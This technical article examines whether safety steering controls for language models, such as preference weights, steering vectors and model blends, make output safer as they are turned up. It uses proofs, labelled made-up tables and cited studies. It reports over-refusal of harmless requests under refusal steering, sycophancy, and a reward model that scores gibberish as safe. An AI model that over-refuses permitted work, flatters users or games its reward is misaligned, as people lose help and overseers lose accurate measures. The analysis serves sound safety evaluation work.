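# Testing whether safety steering controls respond monotonically across their whole range

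## What is a safety steering control, and what should turning it up do?

A safety steering control is an adjustable input or intervention that makes a language model's behaviour more or less safe without retraining the model. The simplest kind is a sentence in the prompt. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a model on prompts that open with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Each prompt then briefly defines the two objectives and instructs the model to prioritise the one with the higher percentage when they conflict. An operator who runs a homework helper for children might set harmlessness to 90%, while a company that sells tools to security researchers might set it to 30%.

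Someone who turns a safety control up from 80% to 90% will expect answers that are at least as safe, though probably less helpful. Turning it down to 70% should do the opposite. Lee and colleagues print their model's replies to a question about which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks, turkeys and other game. At an even split, it gives much the same list and adds advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses. The replies follow the expected order, but they cover only one question at three settings, so they don't show what happens at 70% or 90%, or whether a step up ever makes the model less safe.

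### Where a control can act

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, turn the text so far into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(z) = \frac{e^{a_z}}{\sum_{z'} e^{a_{z'}}}$$

Here $a_z$ is the score of token $z$. The software draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. If "Sure" scores 2, "Sorry" scores 1 and all other tokens have negligible probability, the probabilities of these two are about 73% and 27%. So the same request at the same setting can get an answer on one run and a refusal on the next. An evaluator therefore has to treat safety at a given setting as a rate and estimate it from many responses.

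The percentages in the prompt prefix are preference weights: the stated shares of importance of the objectives, none of them negative, which sum to one. A preference-conditioned model takes them as input along with the user's request $x$, and draws its response $y$ from a distribution that depends on both:

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, w), \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_M = 1$$

The parameters $\theta$ stay the same at every setting. In training, Lee and colleagues rate each response with one reward model per objective (a separate network that scores responses), and the response's reward is the weighted sum of the ratings. A response that rates 2 on harmlessness and −1 on helpfulness gets a reward of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 at a harmlessness weight of 0.8, and −0.1 at a weight of 0.3. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sentence with special tokens and numbers, and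 reports a "clear monotonic relationship" between the weights and the outcomes.

A steering vector acts further inside. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, the activations $h$. The intervention adds a fixed direction $v$ to them:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the setting. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, use the concept of code safety to illustrate the usual way to find $v$. They run a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious prompts through the model, average the activations at one layer over each set, and subtract the malicious average from the safe one. Unlike a percentage, a multiplier has no natural maximum and no common scale. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a strength of 100 to steer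 Gemma-2-9B towards refusal and 2.5 to steer Llama-3-8B. To interpret a setting of 3, one has to know the model, the layer and the length of the vector.

Another approach starts from two finished models, one trained for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and blends their parameters:

$$\theta(w) = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{helpful}} + w\,\theta_{\text{harmless}}$$

Rewarded soups blends a helpful model and a harmless one by taking a weighted average of their parameters, with weight $w$ on the harmless model. At $w = 0.8$, a parameter that equals 0.30 in the helpful model and 0.10 in the harmless one becomes 0.14. Both models must share an architecture and a starting point. The blend is a new network that nobody trained at that setting.

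One can also leave both networks alone and mix their output probabilities. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, run all the models at every step and pick the token $s$ with the largest weighted product, which for two models is

$$\arg\max_s \; \pi_{\text{helpful}}(s)^{\,1-w}\;\pi_{\text{harmless}}(s)^{\,w}$$

Suppose the helpful model assigns probability 0.9 to "Sure" and 0.1 to "Sorry", and the harmless model assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. At $w = 0.5$ the products are 0.42 and 0.28, so the reply opens with "Sure". At $w = 0.7$ they are 0.31 and 0.43, so it opens with "Sorry". Although the formula is smooth in $w$, the first word changes abruptly at about $w = 0.61$, and the rest of the reply follows from that word.

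Hybrid systems combine two kinds of setting. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) multiplies a base model's token probabilities by those of a preference-conditioned model, raised to a power that sets how much the second model counts. The system's behaviour can depend on both the preferences and the power.

### The response curve

The response curve of a control is the measured outcome as a function of the setting. For an outcome that should rise, the curve is monotone if it never falls: for any two settings $s < s'$, the outcome at $s'$ is at least as high as at $s$. Flat stretches are allowed. In the sample replies in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), the model declines to write a sexually explicit scene at harmlessness weights of 0.5 and 0.8, which is consistent with a monotone control.

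The made-up curve below shows the safe-response rate of a preference-conditioned model trained with four harmlessness weights. This rate is the share of harmful requests that get a safe and coherent response.

| Setting | Safe-response rate | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 52% | trained setting |
| 0.40 | 61% | trained setting |
| 0.50 | 55% | between trained settings |
| 0.60 | 70% | trained setting |
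| 0.70 | 73% | between trained settings |
| 0.72 | 85% | between trained settings |
| 0.80 | 88% | trained setting |
| 0.90 | 90% | beyond the range |
| 1.00 | 79% | beyond the range |

The rate drops six points as the setting rises from 0.40 to 0.50. This is a reversal, and there is another between 0.90 and 1.00. Between 0.70 and 0.72, the rate climbs twelve points. For an evaluator who tests every 0.2, this is a jump, meaning a large change over a range narrower than the gap between tested settings. An evaluator who tests every 0.005 might see a steep but ordinary slope there. A jump doesn't necessarily break monotonicity, and this one goes in the right direction, but the system behaves very differently at 0.72 than at 0.70.

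The trained settings are those used to train or build the model, here 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They cover the conditioning range, 0.2 to 0.8, so a claim about 0.5 is interpolation, while a claim about 0.9 or 1.0 is extrapolation. An evaluator who tests only the trained settings will record 52, 61, 70 and 88, an increase at every step, and will miss both reversals and the jump.

The room for extrapolation depends on the kind of control. He et al. trained on eleven pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, so their conditioning range covers every allowed setting, and they rightly describe their tests on new weights as interpolation. For a blend of two models, the only trained settings are the two ends, 0 and 1. A steering vector is an awkward case because the model itself was trained at a multiplier of zero.

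### What gets measured

Evaluators most often report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response. The requests may be plain, or an attacker may have worded them to get around the model's training. On its own, this rate can make a control look better than it is, because too strong an intervention can reduce the model's output to repetition or nonsense, which counts as harmless. To guard against this, *TRACE* (2026) raises its steering strength above the default only if attack success falls and the text also meets four quality limits. One limit allows at most 20 of 200 initially safe responses to go from passing a basic text check to failing it.

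The safe-response rate includes the same precaution, because it counts only responses that are both safe and coherent. Suppose 200 harmful requests produce 150 safe and coherent responses, 20 harmful ones and 30 pieces of gibberish. Turning the control up one step changes those counts to 120, 10 and 70. The attack success rate halves, from 10% to 5%, which is an improvement, but the safe-response rate falls from 75% to 60%, which is a reversal.

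Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and evaluators measure it on a separate set of prompts that a good assistant should answer. It normally rises with the setting. Joad and colleagues found that stronger steering towards refusal made models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. In *OPIUM* (2026), a refusal vector that cut attack success from 32.5% to 14.1% also cut full compliance with harmless requests from 56.3% to 38.4%. This side effect is expected and doesn't count as a reversal. Operators hope that the control will trigger refusals of unsafe requests at a lower setting than refusals of safe ones. In the examples in *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025), refusals began at a strength of around 0.4 on an unsafe query and around 0.6 on a safe one, which leaves a usable range between them.

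The last outcome is general ability, measured by scores on tests unrelated to safety, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). *BarrierSteer* (2026) tracks all of these outcomes except coherence for a single control. On the small model Qwen2-1.5B, over-refusal rose and MMLU fell at every step up. The success rate of adaptive attacks, which attackers tailor to their target, mostly fell but rose once near the top of the range, by an amount that could well be noise. A claim that a control is monotone therefore needs to specify the outcome and the direction in which it should move.

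### Why a reversal matters

An operator usually turns a safety control up for a specific reason, such as reports of abuse or a launch in a market with younger users. With the made-up curve above, an operator who responds to trouble at 0.4 by moving to 0.5 gets 60 fewer safe responses per thousand harmful requests. The model probably also refuses more harmless requests. These extra refusals make the mistake hard to notice, because they look like a sign that the control is working.

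Reversals also undermine the statistical procedures people use to choose a setting. One standard procedure, conformal risk control, takes a sample of test cases and picks the lowest setting at which the average loss (here, the rate of bad outcomes), plus a small allowance, stays under a chosen limit. Angelopoulos (2026) notes in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the procedure's guarantee holds when the loss never rises with the setting, but that it "can fail arbitrarily badly" otherwise.

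Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show how the rate of bad outcomes can exceed its limit when the loss is not monotone. In their counterexample, 100 settings each give a bad outcome 20% of the time, independently of one another, and one last setting never does. The limit is 10%, and the sample has 50 cases. Any single bad setting has only about a 2% chance of passing, but the procedure takes the first setting that passes, so it picks a bad one about 85% of the time, and the expected rate of bad outcomes is 17%. This cannot happen with a monotone loss, because a case that comes out well at one setting comes out well at every higher one, so the settings can't pass by chance independently of one another. Monotonicity must hold for every case, which is a stricter requirement than a curve that rises on average. Larger samples reduce the problem.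 For 100 settings, Aldirawi and colleagues bound the excess over the limit at 0.056 with 1,000 cases and at 0.018 with 10,000, provided that the top setting itself meets the limit.

### Filters are monotone by construction

Some safety controls never reverse. A content filter gives each item a risk score and blocks those that reach a threshold $t$, so the blocked set is

$$B(t) = \{x : \text{score}(x) \ge t\}$$

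If the threshold is lowered from $t$ to $t'$, $B(t')$ contains every item in $B(t)$ and may contain new ones. Microsoft's *content filters* for its hosted models work this way. The loosest active configuration blocks high-severity content, the next also blocks medium, and the strictest also blocks low. Google's *Safety settings* for its Gemini models have the same nested structure, but use the probability that content is unsafe instead of its severity. For a fixed stream of content, a stricter threshold cannot let through a harmful item that a looser one stopped. This is true even if the classifier is poor, although the filter will then be poor at every threshold.

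Even here, only some outcomes are guaranteed to move in one direction. Lowering the threshold can never reduce the number of harmful or harmless items blocked, but it can raise or lower the share of blocked items that are harmless. For example, 1 of 10 blocked items might be harmless at a high threshold, 1 of 20 at a slightly lower one, and 12 of 40 at a still lower one, so the share falls from 10% to 5% and then rises to 30%. Aldirawi and colleagues make the general point that a loss that balances competing errors is not necessarily monotone, even when the sets are nested.

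Nothing similar links a steered model's response at 0.9 to its response at 0.8. The new setting shifts the probabilities of all the tokens, so the model writes a different text and can answer a request at 0.9 that it refused at 0.8. If a model maximised the weighted reward perfectly, its harmlessness reward would never fall as the harmlessness weight rose, but this would come from its training, not from how the control works. Steering vectors lack even that support from training, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive cases in which the probability of a token from the target concept rises with the multiplier, peaks and then falls.

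## Does theory say that a higher safety setting must give safer behaviour?

A higher safety weight must give safer behaviour if training maximises the weighted reward perfectly and does nothing else. But the standard training objective also penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and with that penalty even a perfectly trained model can become less safe as its safety weight rises. Both results concern preference weights, not steering vectors.

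### The proof without a penalty

A model's policy assigns a probability to every possible response to each request. Let $S$ be a policy's average safety reward and $H$ its average helpfulness reward. At safety weight $w$, the best policy maximizes $wS + (1-w)H$.

Take two settings $w < w'$. Suppose the best policy earns $(S, H)$ at the first and $(S', H')$ at the second. Each policy does at least as well at its own setting as the other would, so

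$$wS + (1-w)H \;\ge\; wS' + (1-w)H'$$

$$w'S' + (1-w')H' \;\ge\; w'S + (1-w')H$$

Adding the two inequalities and collecting terms gives

$$(w'-w)\,\big[(S'-H') - (S-H)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

Since $w'$ is larger than $w$, the bracket can't be negative, so $S - H$ never falls as the weight rises. If $S$ fell, $H$ would therefore have to fall at least as far. The second policy would then be worse on both rewards, so the first policy would beat it at $w'$, which contradicts the second inequality. So $S$ can't fall and, by the same reasoning, $H$ can't rise.

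For example, suppose a model can follow only three policies: a permissive one with $S = 2$ and $H = 9$, a balanced one with $S = 5$ and $H = 7$, and a strict one with $S = 8$ and $H = 1$. Their weighted rewards are $9 - 7w$, $7 - 2w$ and $1 + 7w$. The permissive policy is best up to $w = 0.4$, the balanced one from there to about 0.67, and the strict one above that. As $w$ increases, the safety reward never falls, but it jumps from 2 to 5 and then from 5 to 8, so the theorem does not rule out sudden changes.

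Economists call results of this kind monotone comparative statics. Fornasier, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2024), in *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals*, prove a general version, which they credit to earlier work. If one minimises $F + \alpha G$ over any set of options whatever, raising $\alpha$ never makes $G$ larger at the minimum. To apply this to a safety weight, divide the weighted reward by $1-w$, which doesn't change which policy is best:

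$$H + \frac{w}{1-w}\,S$$

Moving $w$ from 0.5 to 0.8 is therefore the same as raising the multiplier on safety from 1 to 4 and leaving helpfulness alone.

At exactly $w = 0.4$, the permissive and balanced policies tie, and training could produce either. Such ties are rare. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) show in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization* that with two objectives, optimal policies can differ in their rewards at most countably many weights.

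With three or more objectives, the guarantee depends on how the other weights change. Suppose one policy earns 8 for safety, 8 for helpfulness and 0 for humour, and another earns 2, 0 and 10. At weights of 0.3, 0.7 and 0, the first policy has the higher weighted total, 8.0 to 0.6. At weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6, the second does, 6.8 to 3.2. The safety weight has risen, but the safety reward has dropped from 8 to 2. This can't happen if the other weights keep their proportions, because the rest of the sum then behaves like a single objective. Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben (2023), in *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives*, met a related difficulty when extending an older search method that relies on an intermediate weight giving an outcome between its two neighbours. They prove that this holds for two objectives but can fail for more, so they designed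 their own method to work without it.

### A check on published trade-off plots

Papers on preference-conditioned models usually plot the safety reward against the helpfulness reward, with one point per setting, but often don't label the points with their settings. Even so, a reader can sometimes tell that a reward moved in the opposite direction to its weight. Suppose a plot shows the (safety, helpfulness) points (1.0, 3.0), (1.4, 2.7), (1.3, 2.2), (1.9, 1.8) and (2.3, 0.9). The third point is worse than the second on both rewards. If the third had the higher safety weight, safety fell as the safety weight rose. If it had the lower safety weight, helpfulness rose as the helpfulness weight fell.

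This check needs no theory or access to the model. Finding a dominated point (one worse than another on both rewards) can reveal a fault, but finding none doesn't show that the control works. A control wired backwards, so that 90% produces what 10% should, could still trace a perfect curve with no dominated points. The check also fails if the plot includes only undominated points, and a point dominated by a narrow margin may be noise. Summary scores can't replace the plotted points. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that an agent that ignores the stated preference can still do well on the standard scores.

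### What the penalty changes

Reward models are imperfect judges, and a model trained too hard against one can get worse while its reward goes up. The usual remedy, which Shi and colleagues describe as the standard formulation, is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is a strength $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate:

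$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

For a single request, let $p(y)$ be the reference model's probability of response $y$, and let $s(y)$ and $h(y)$ be that response's safety and helpfulness rewards. The aim is now to find the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\big[w\,s(y) + (1-w)\,h(y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The solution is

$$q_w(y) = \frac{1}{Z_w}\; p(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{w\,s(y) + (1-w)\,h(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

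where $Z_w$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. For any $q$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z_w - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_w)$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is at its largest, zero, only when $q = q_w$.

The next step is to find how the average safety reward changes with $w$. A small increase in $w$ shifts probability towards responses whose $s - h$ is above average:

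$$\frac{d q_w(y)}{dw} = \frac{q_w(y)}{\beta}\Big[\big(s(y)-h(y)\big) - \mathbb{E}[s-h]\Big]$$

Multiplying by $s(y)$ and summing over responses gives the slope of the response curve:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[s]}{dw} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s) - \mathrm{Cov}(s,h)}{\beta}$$

The distributions $q_w$ form an exponential family, and the slope follows from the textbook property that, for such families, the first derivatives of $\log Z$ are averages and the second derivatives are covariances (lecture slides, Brown University, 2013). The variance and covariance here are over different responses to the same request at the current setting. For a set of requests, the slope is the average of the slopes for each request.

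The variance is never negative, but the covariance can exceed it. Suppose the safety rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the helpfulness rewards have one of 3, their correlation is 0.5 and $\beta = 1$. The covariance is $0.5 \times 1 \times 3 = 1.5$, so the slope is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. Each increase of 0.1 in the safety weight then lowers the average safety reward by 0.05, even though the model has no training error.

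If the two rewards follow a joint normal distribution under the reference model, their variances and covariance are the same at every setting, so the reversal extends over the whole range. The table shows the gains over the reference model.

| Safety weight | Safety gain | Helpfulness gain | KL divergence from reference | Safety gain if divergence stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 9.00 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
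| 0.25 | 1.38 | 7.13 | 2.84 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 5.25 | 1.63 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 1.13 | 3.38 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Training for helpfulness alone gives a safer model here than training for safety alone. Each row is worse than the row above it on both rewards. So a dominated point on a plot always means a reversal, but when there is a penalty, it doesn't prove that training fell short.

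A smaller example shows why this happens. Someone asks how to clean a bathroom with bleach, and the reference model is equally likely to give a careful answer, which warns against mixing bleach with ammonia, or a muddled one. The careful answer scores 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, and the muddled one scores 0 for both. With all the weight on helpfulness and $\beta = 1$, the probability of the careful answer is $e^3/(e^3+1)$, or 95%. With all the weight on safety, it is $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. Both objectives favour the careful answer, but its lead is 3 points on helpfulness and only 1 on safety. Moving weight to safety therefore shrinks the difference in total reward, and the penalty keeps the model closer to the reference model's even split.

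Dividing the objective by $1-w$, as before, shows this in symbols. The multiplier on safety becomes $w/(1-w)$, but the penalty strength also changes, to $\beta/(1-w)$. Moving $w$ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the safety multiplier by a factor of 4 and the penalty strength by a factor of 2.5.

A reversal can occur on a given request only if the correlation between the two rewards exceeds the ratio of their standard deviations, $\mathrm{sd}(s)/\mathrm{sd}(h)$, which is one third in the worked case. This seems unlikely for plainly harmful requests, where the unsafe answer pleases the user and the covariance is probably negative. It is more plausible for medical, legal or household questions, where a good answer is both safer and more useful. If both rewards have the same standard deviation over the responses to a request, the slope is proportional to one minus the correlation, so it can't be negative.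 Putting the rewards on a common scale should therefore help, although a scale that equalises their standard deviations over a whole batch of requests may not equalise them within each request.

A related formula applies to training. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that a small penalised training step changes each objective's average reward in proportion to that reward's covariance with the weighted reward. In the worked case, this covariance is positive at every setting, so every training run makes the model safer than the reference. A developer would therefore find the reversal only by comparing the trained models with each other.

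The reversal can also occur when two models are combined during decoding, without training a model at the intermediate weights. If a helpful model and a harmless one are both perfectly trained from the same reference with the same $\beta$, raising their response probabilities to the powers $1-w$ and $w$ respectively, multiplying the results and normalising gives exactly $q_w$. The decoding method of Shi and colleagues approximates this product one token at a time, so it can produce the same reversal.

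### Two ways to restore the guarantee

The simplest remedy is to leave the helpfulness weight alone. If training maximises $a\,s + b\,h$ minus the penalty, and only $a$ changes, then the slope of the average safety reward with respect to $a$ is

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[s]}{da} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\beta} \;\ge\; 0$$

In the worked case the slope is now +1. In the bleach example, with $b = 1$, raising $a$ from 0 to 1 lifts the careful answer from 95% to 98%. The lemma of Fornasier and colleagues gives the same conclusion on weaker assumptions. Here $F$ is the helpfulness term and the penalty together, and it stays fixed, so raising $a$ can't reduce safety even if the network can represent only some policies. A developer who prefers percentages can get the same effect with a penalty strength of $\beta(1-w)$ at safety weight $w$, for any $w$ below 1.

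The other remedy is to fix how far the model may move from the reference, instead of fixing the penalty for moving. The policy for every setting is then chosen from the same set, so the first proof applies again. In the last column of the table, which uses this scheme, the safety gain rises from 0.50 to 1.00. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) takes this approach in an experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, holding the target divergence at 0.1 and adjusting $\beta$ during training so that weights can be compared fairly. An evaluator with access to the training configuration should check which scheme the developer used, because two controls both set to "80% harmless" can have different guarantees.

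### Where real systems depart from the theorem

Real training stops short of the optimum. Suppose each policy's weighted reward, less any penalty, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible at its setting. In the cases where the theorem holds exactly for perfect training, repeating the proof with this slack gives

$$S' \;\ge\; S - \varepsilon\,\frac{2 - w - w'}{w' - w}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, safety can fall by up to 0.09 between settings of 0.5 and 0.6, and by up to 0.99 between 0.50 and 0.51. The theorem therefore guarantees very little about neighbouring settings, even for a well-trained model. The shortfall also varies from model to model. Lu and Jiang used nine existing methods of combining objectives to train small models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, one method failed to learn and the other eight sacrificed accuracy to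 improve concision and clarity. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum did so.

The proof also assumes that the policy at each setting can be chosen freely. But a preference-conditioned model uses one set of parameters for all settings, so a training update that improves the policy at 0.9 can make it worse at 0.6. Lee and colleagues show that a single model retains approximately optimal trade-offs if it is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy at every setting, but they argue that sampling the preference weights from a fixed distribution leaves the hardest settings under-trained. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained models follow their preference weights in practice. The assumption has even less support for a blend of two models' parameters, because Shi and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for a given preference weight need not be among the blends.

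Some trade-offs aren't optimal for any weighted sum. If we add a fourth policy with $S = 6$ and $H = 4$ to the earlier three, no other policy beats it on both rewards. Yet no weight selects it, because the balanced policy scores higher at weights below 0.75 and the strict one scores higher above 0.6. Raimundo and colleagues note that this affects every such point that lacks a supporting line. If the model could choose at random between the balanced and strict policies, it would average 6.5 and 4, which is better than the fourth policy. But without a penalty, such a mixture is optimal only at exactly $w = 2/3$. This limitation doesn't cause reversals, but an operator who wants a safety reward of about 6 will find that it jumps from 5 to 8.

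The largest gap is probably between the safety reward and the safe-response rate. The theorem's guarantee covers a reward model's average score over the training requests, while an evaluator counts safe and coherent responses to harmful requests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies this kind of gap for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs. It shows that optimising a reward makes any measured behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour and the exponential of the scaled reward have a positive covariance under the starting model. The effect can change sign as optimisation gets stronger, because rare responses with extremely high rewards come to dominate the covariance.

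The same thing can happen to a safety control. Suppose that, on a harmful request, the reference model complies 49% of the time, refuses clearly 50% of the time and produces gibberish 1% of the time. The safety reward model scores these responses 0, 2 and, by mistake, 6, respectively. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose all three are equally helpful, so only the safety weight $a$ matters.

| Safety weight $a$ | Average safety reward | Safe-response rate |
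|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 66% |
| 1 | 3.84 | 45% |

The safety reward rises throughout, as the theorem requires, but the safe-response rate rises and then falls below its starting point. By the end, almost half of the responses are gibberish.

How often this happens depends on the quality of the reward model. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) found that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than models trained on only one, which is a reason to keep the two scores separate. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment* takes a further precaution by training against reward models built on a 4-billion-parameter network and evaluating with ones built on a 32-billion-parameter network. Scoring a sweep this way can reveal some reversals that the training reward would hide, although the larger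 models' scores are still not counts of safe responses.

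## What happens to safety as activation steering is made stronger?

Steering more strongly towards a concept usually brings more of it into the output, until the text breaks down. So if an operator keeps raising a safety vector's multiplier, the safe-response rate must eventually fall. The practical question is where the fall begins. Few sweeps of the multiplier have measured safety outcomes, and researchers have mostly summarised the results in ways that would hide such a fall.

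### From two sets of texts to one vector

A steering vector is usually the difference between the mean activations on two sets of prompts. For example, a made-up model might have only two activations per token (real ones have thousands). If safe prompts average (3, 1) at the chosen layer and malicious prompts average (1, 2), the vector is (2, −1). Adding it moves a new prompt with activations (1, 3) to (2, 2.5) at a multiplier of 0.5 and to (3, 2) at a multiplier of 1. The later layers then take the shifted activations as input.

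Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a language model write 500 texts expressing the target concept, ran them through the model they wanted to steer, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each text. To get the steering vector, they subtracted the averaged activations of 500 contrasting texts, which were either about the opposite concept or generated from an empty prompt by the model they wanted to steer. They added this vector at every position of the prompt, usually at a middle layer. Steering still worked with only ten texts in each set.

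### Tokens can peak while the concept keeps rising

Their theorems apply to a simplified model. Every token in it belongs to exactly one concept, each context contains tokens from a single concept, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of token $z$ after the texts that express the target concept, minus its average after the other texts. Steering with multiplier $\alpha$ then adds $\alpha M(z)$ to the token's score, apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens, and the softmax gives

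$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{Z_\alpha}$$

where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the same form as the penalised policy in the previous section, with $M$ in place of the reward, so the slope is similar too:

$$\frac{d p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\big[M(z) - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[M]\big]$$

A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the current average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with a high $M$, which raises the average until it eventually exceeds the $M$ of every token except those with the highest. The probability of most tokens therefore rises and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower multiplier than tokens inside it.

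Suppose a model can open its reply to a harmful request with one of six words. "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" belong to the target concept, refusal, and have $M$ values of 2.7 and 1.6. "Sure" and "Here" belong to compliance and have values of −1.6 and −1.1. "The" and "A" belong to neither concept and have a value of 0.

| Multiplier | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | Refusal in total | "The" or "A" | "Sure" or "Here" |
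|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 24% | 34% | 13% | 53% |
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 68% | 30% | 98% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 87% | 13% | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The probability of "Unfortunately" peaks at about 42%, near a multiplier of 1.25, and then falls as "Sorry" becomes more likely. Someone who tracked only "Unfortunately" would report a reversal, although the model refuses more often at every step. The theorem's reversals occur only in the probabilities of single tokens. The target concept's total probability always rises with the multiplier, along an S-shaped curve. This is because every token in the concept has a higher $M$ than every token outside it, so any shift towards high $M$ moves probability into the concept.

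Other concepts have no such guarantee. The combined probability of "The" and "A" rises from 10% to 13% and then falls almost to zero. In general, a concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest values of $M$ loses all its probability as the multiplier becomes very large or very negative. If a vector targets refusal, cautious advice might become more common at moderate strengths and disappear at high ones.

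### What strong steering does to the text

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Cross-entropy, the standard measure of this error, is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually come next. Close to zero, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show, it grows with the square of the multiplier:

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\;\alpha^2$$

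The bar denotes an average over contexts. There is no linear term in $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model already minimizes this error, so a small push in either direction raises it only slightly. In the six-word example, the variance is about 1.1, so a multiplier of 0.1 adds about 0.006 to the error, and a multiplier of 0.2 adds four times as much.

The simplified model becomes inaccurate at large multipliers. Its scores grow without limit until the tokens with the highest $M$ take all the probability, whereas real transformers normalise their activations to a standard size before converting them into scores. For example, two prompts with activations (1, 3) and (4, 0) become (0.32, 0.95) and (1, 0) when rescaled to length 1, and these point in quite different directions. Adding 100 times the earlier steering vector, (2, −1), before rescaling gives (0.90, −0.43) and (0.90, −0.44), which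 are almost the same as the rescaled steering vector, (0.89, −0.45). Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove more generally that, as the multiplier grows, a transformer's scores converge to values that depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt.

In this limit, if the software applies the safety vector at every position, including the words the model has just written, each new token comes from the same fixed distribution regardless of the text before it. A refusal needs particular words in a particular order, so the output can't be a coherent refusal, even if the distribution favours words like "sorry". The safe-response rate and the attack success rate must therefore both fall towards zero.

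Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a two-step search. The developer first finds the largest multiplier at which the output hasn't degenerated, then searches below it for the multiplier at which the output expresses the concept most strongly while staying within a fixed limit on lost quality.

### How well the predictions hold

They tested the theory on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and on 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and sycophancy. At each multiplier they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and a judge model labelled whether each completion expressed the concept. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around a multiplier of zero in every model and levelled off at large multipliers, as the limit implies. Most of the individual tokens they plotted rose and then fell.

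The prediction of an S-shaped curve was less reliable; the paper's appendix describes it as "more often true than false". Curves were messier for lying than for joy, and steering at early layers produced more exceptions. For some concepts and layers, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens over a range of multipliers, so the text degenerated and drifted away from the concept.

One departure from a monotonic response was mostly a labelling error. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured rate of evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge model had wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt that gave examples of related words not to count removed most of that rise.

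A lenient judge can also hide a real decline. The standard judging prompt accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. This probably helps explain why Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a differently shaped curve. They swept multipliers from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B for 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The trait score typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate multiplier and then fell. Coherence and relevance dropped throughout and approached zero at large multipliers.

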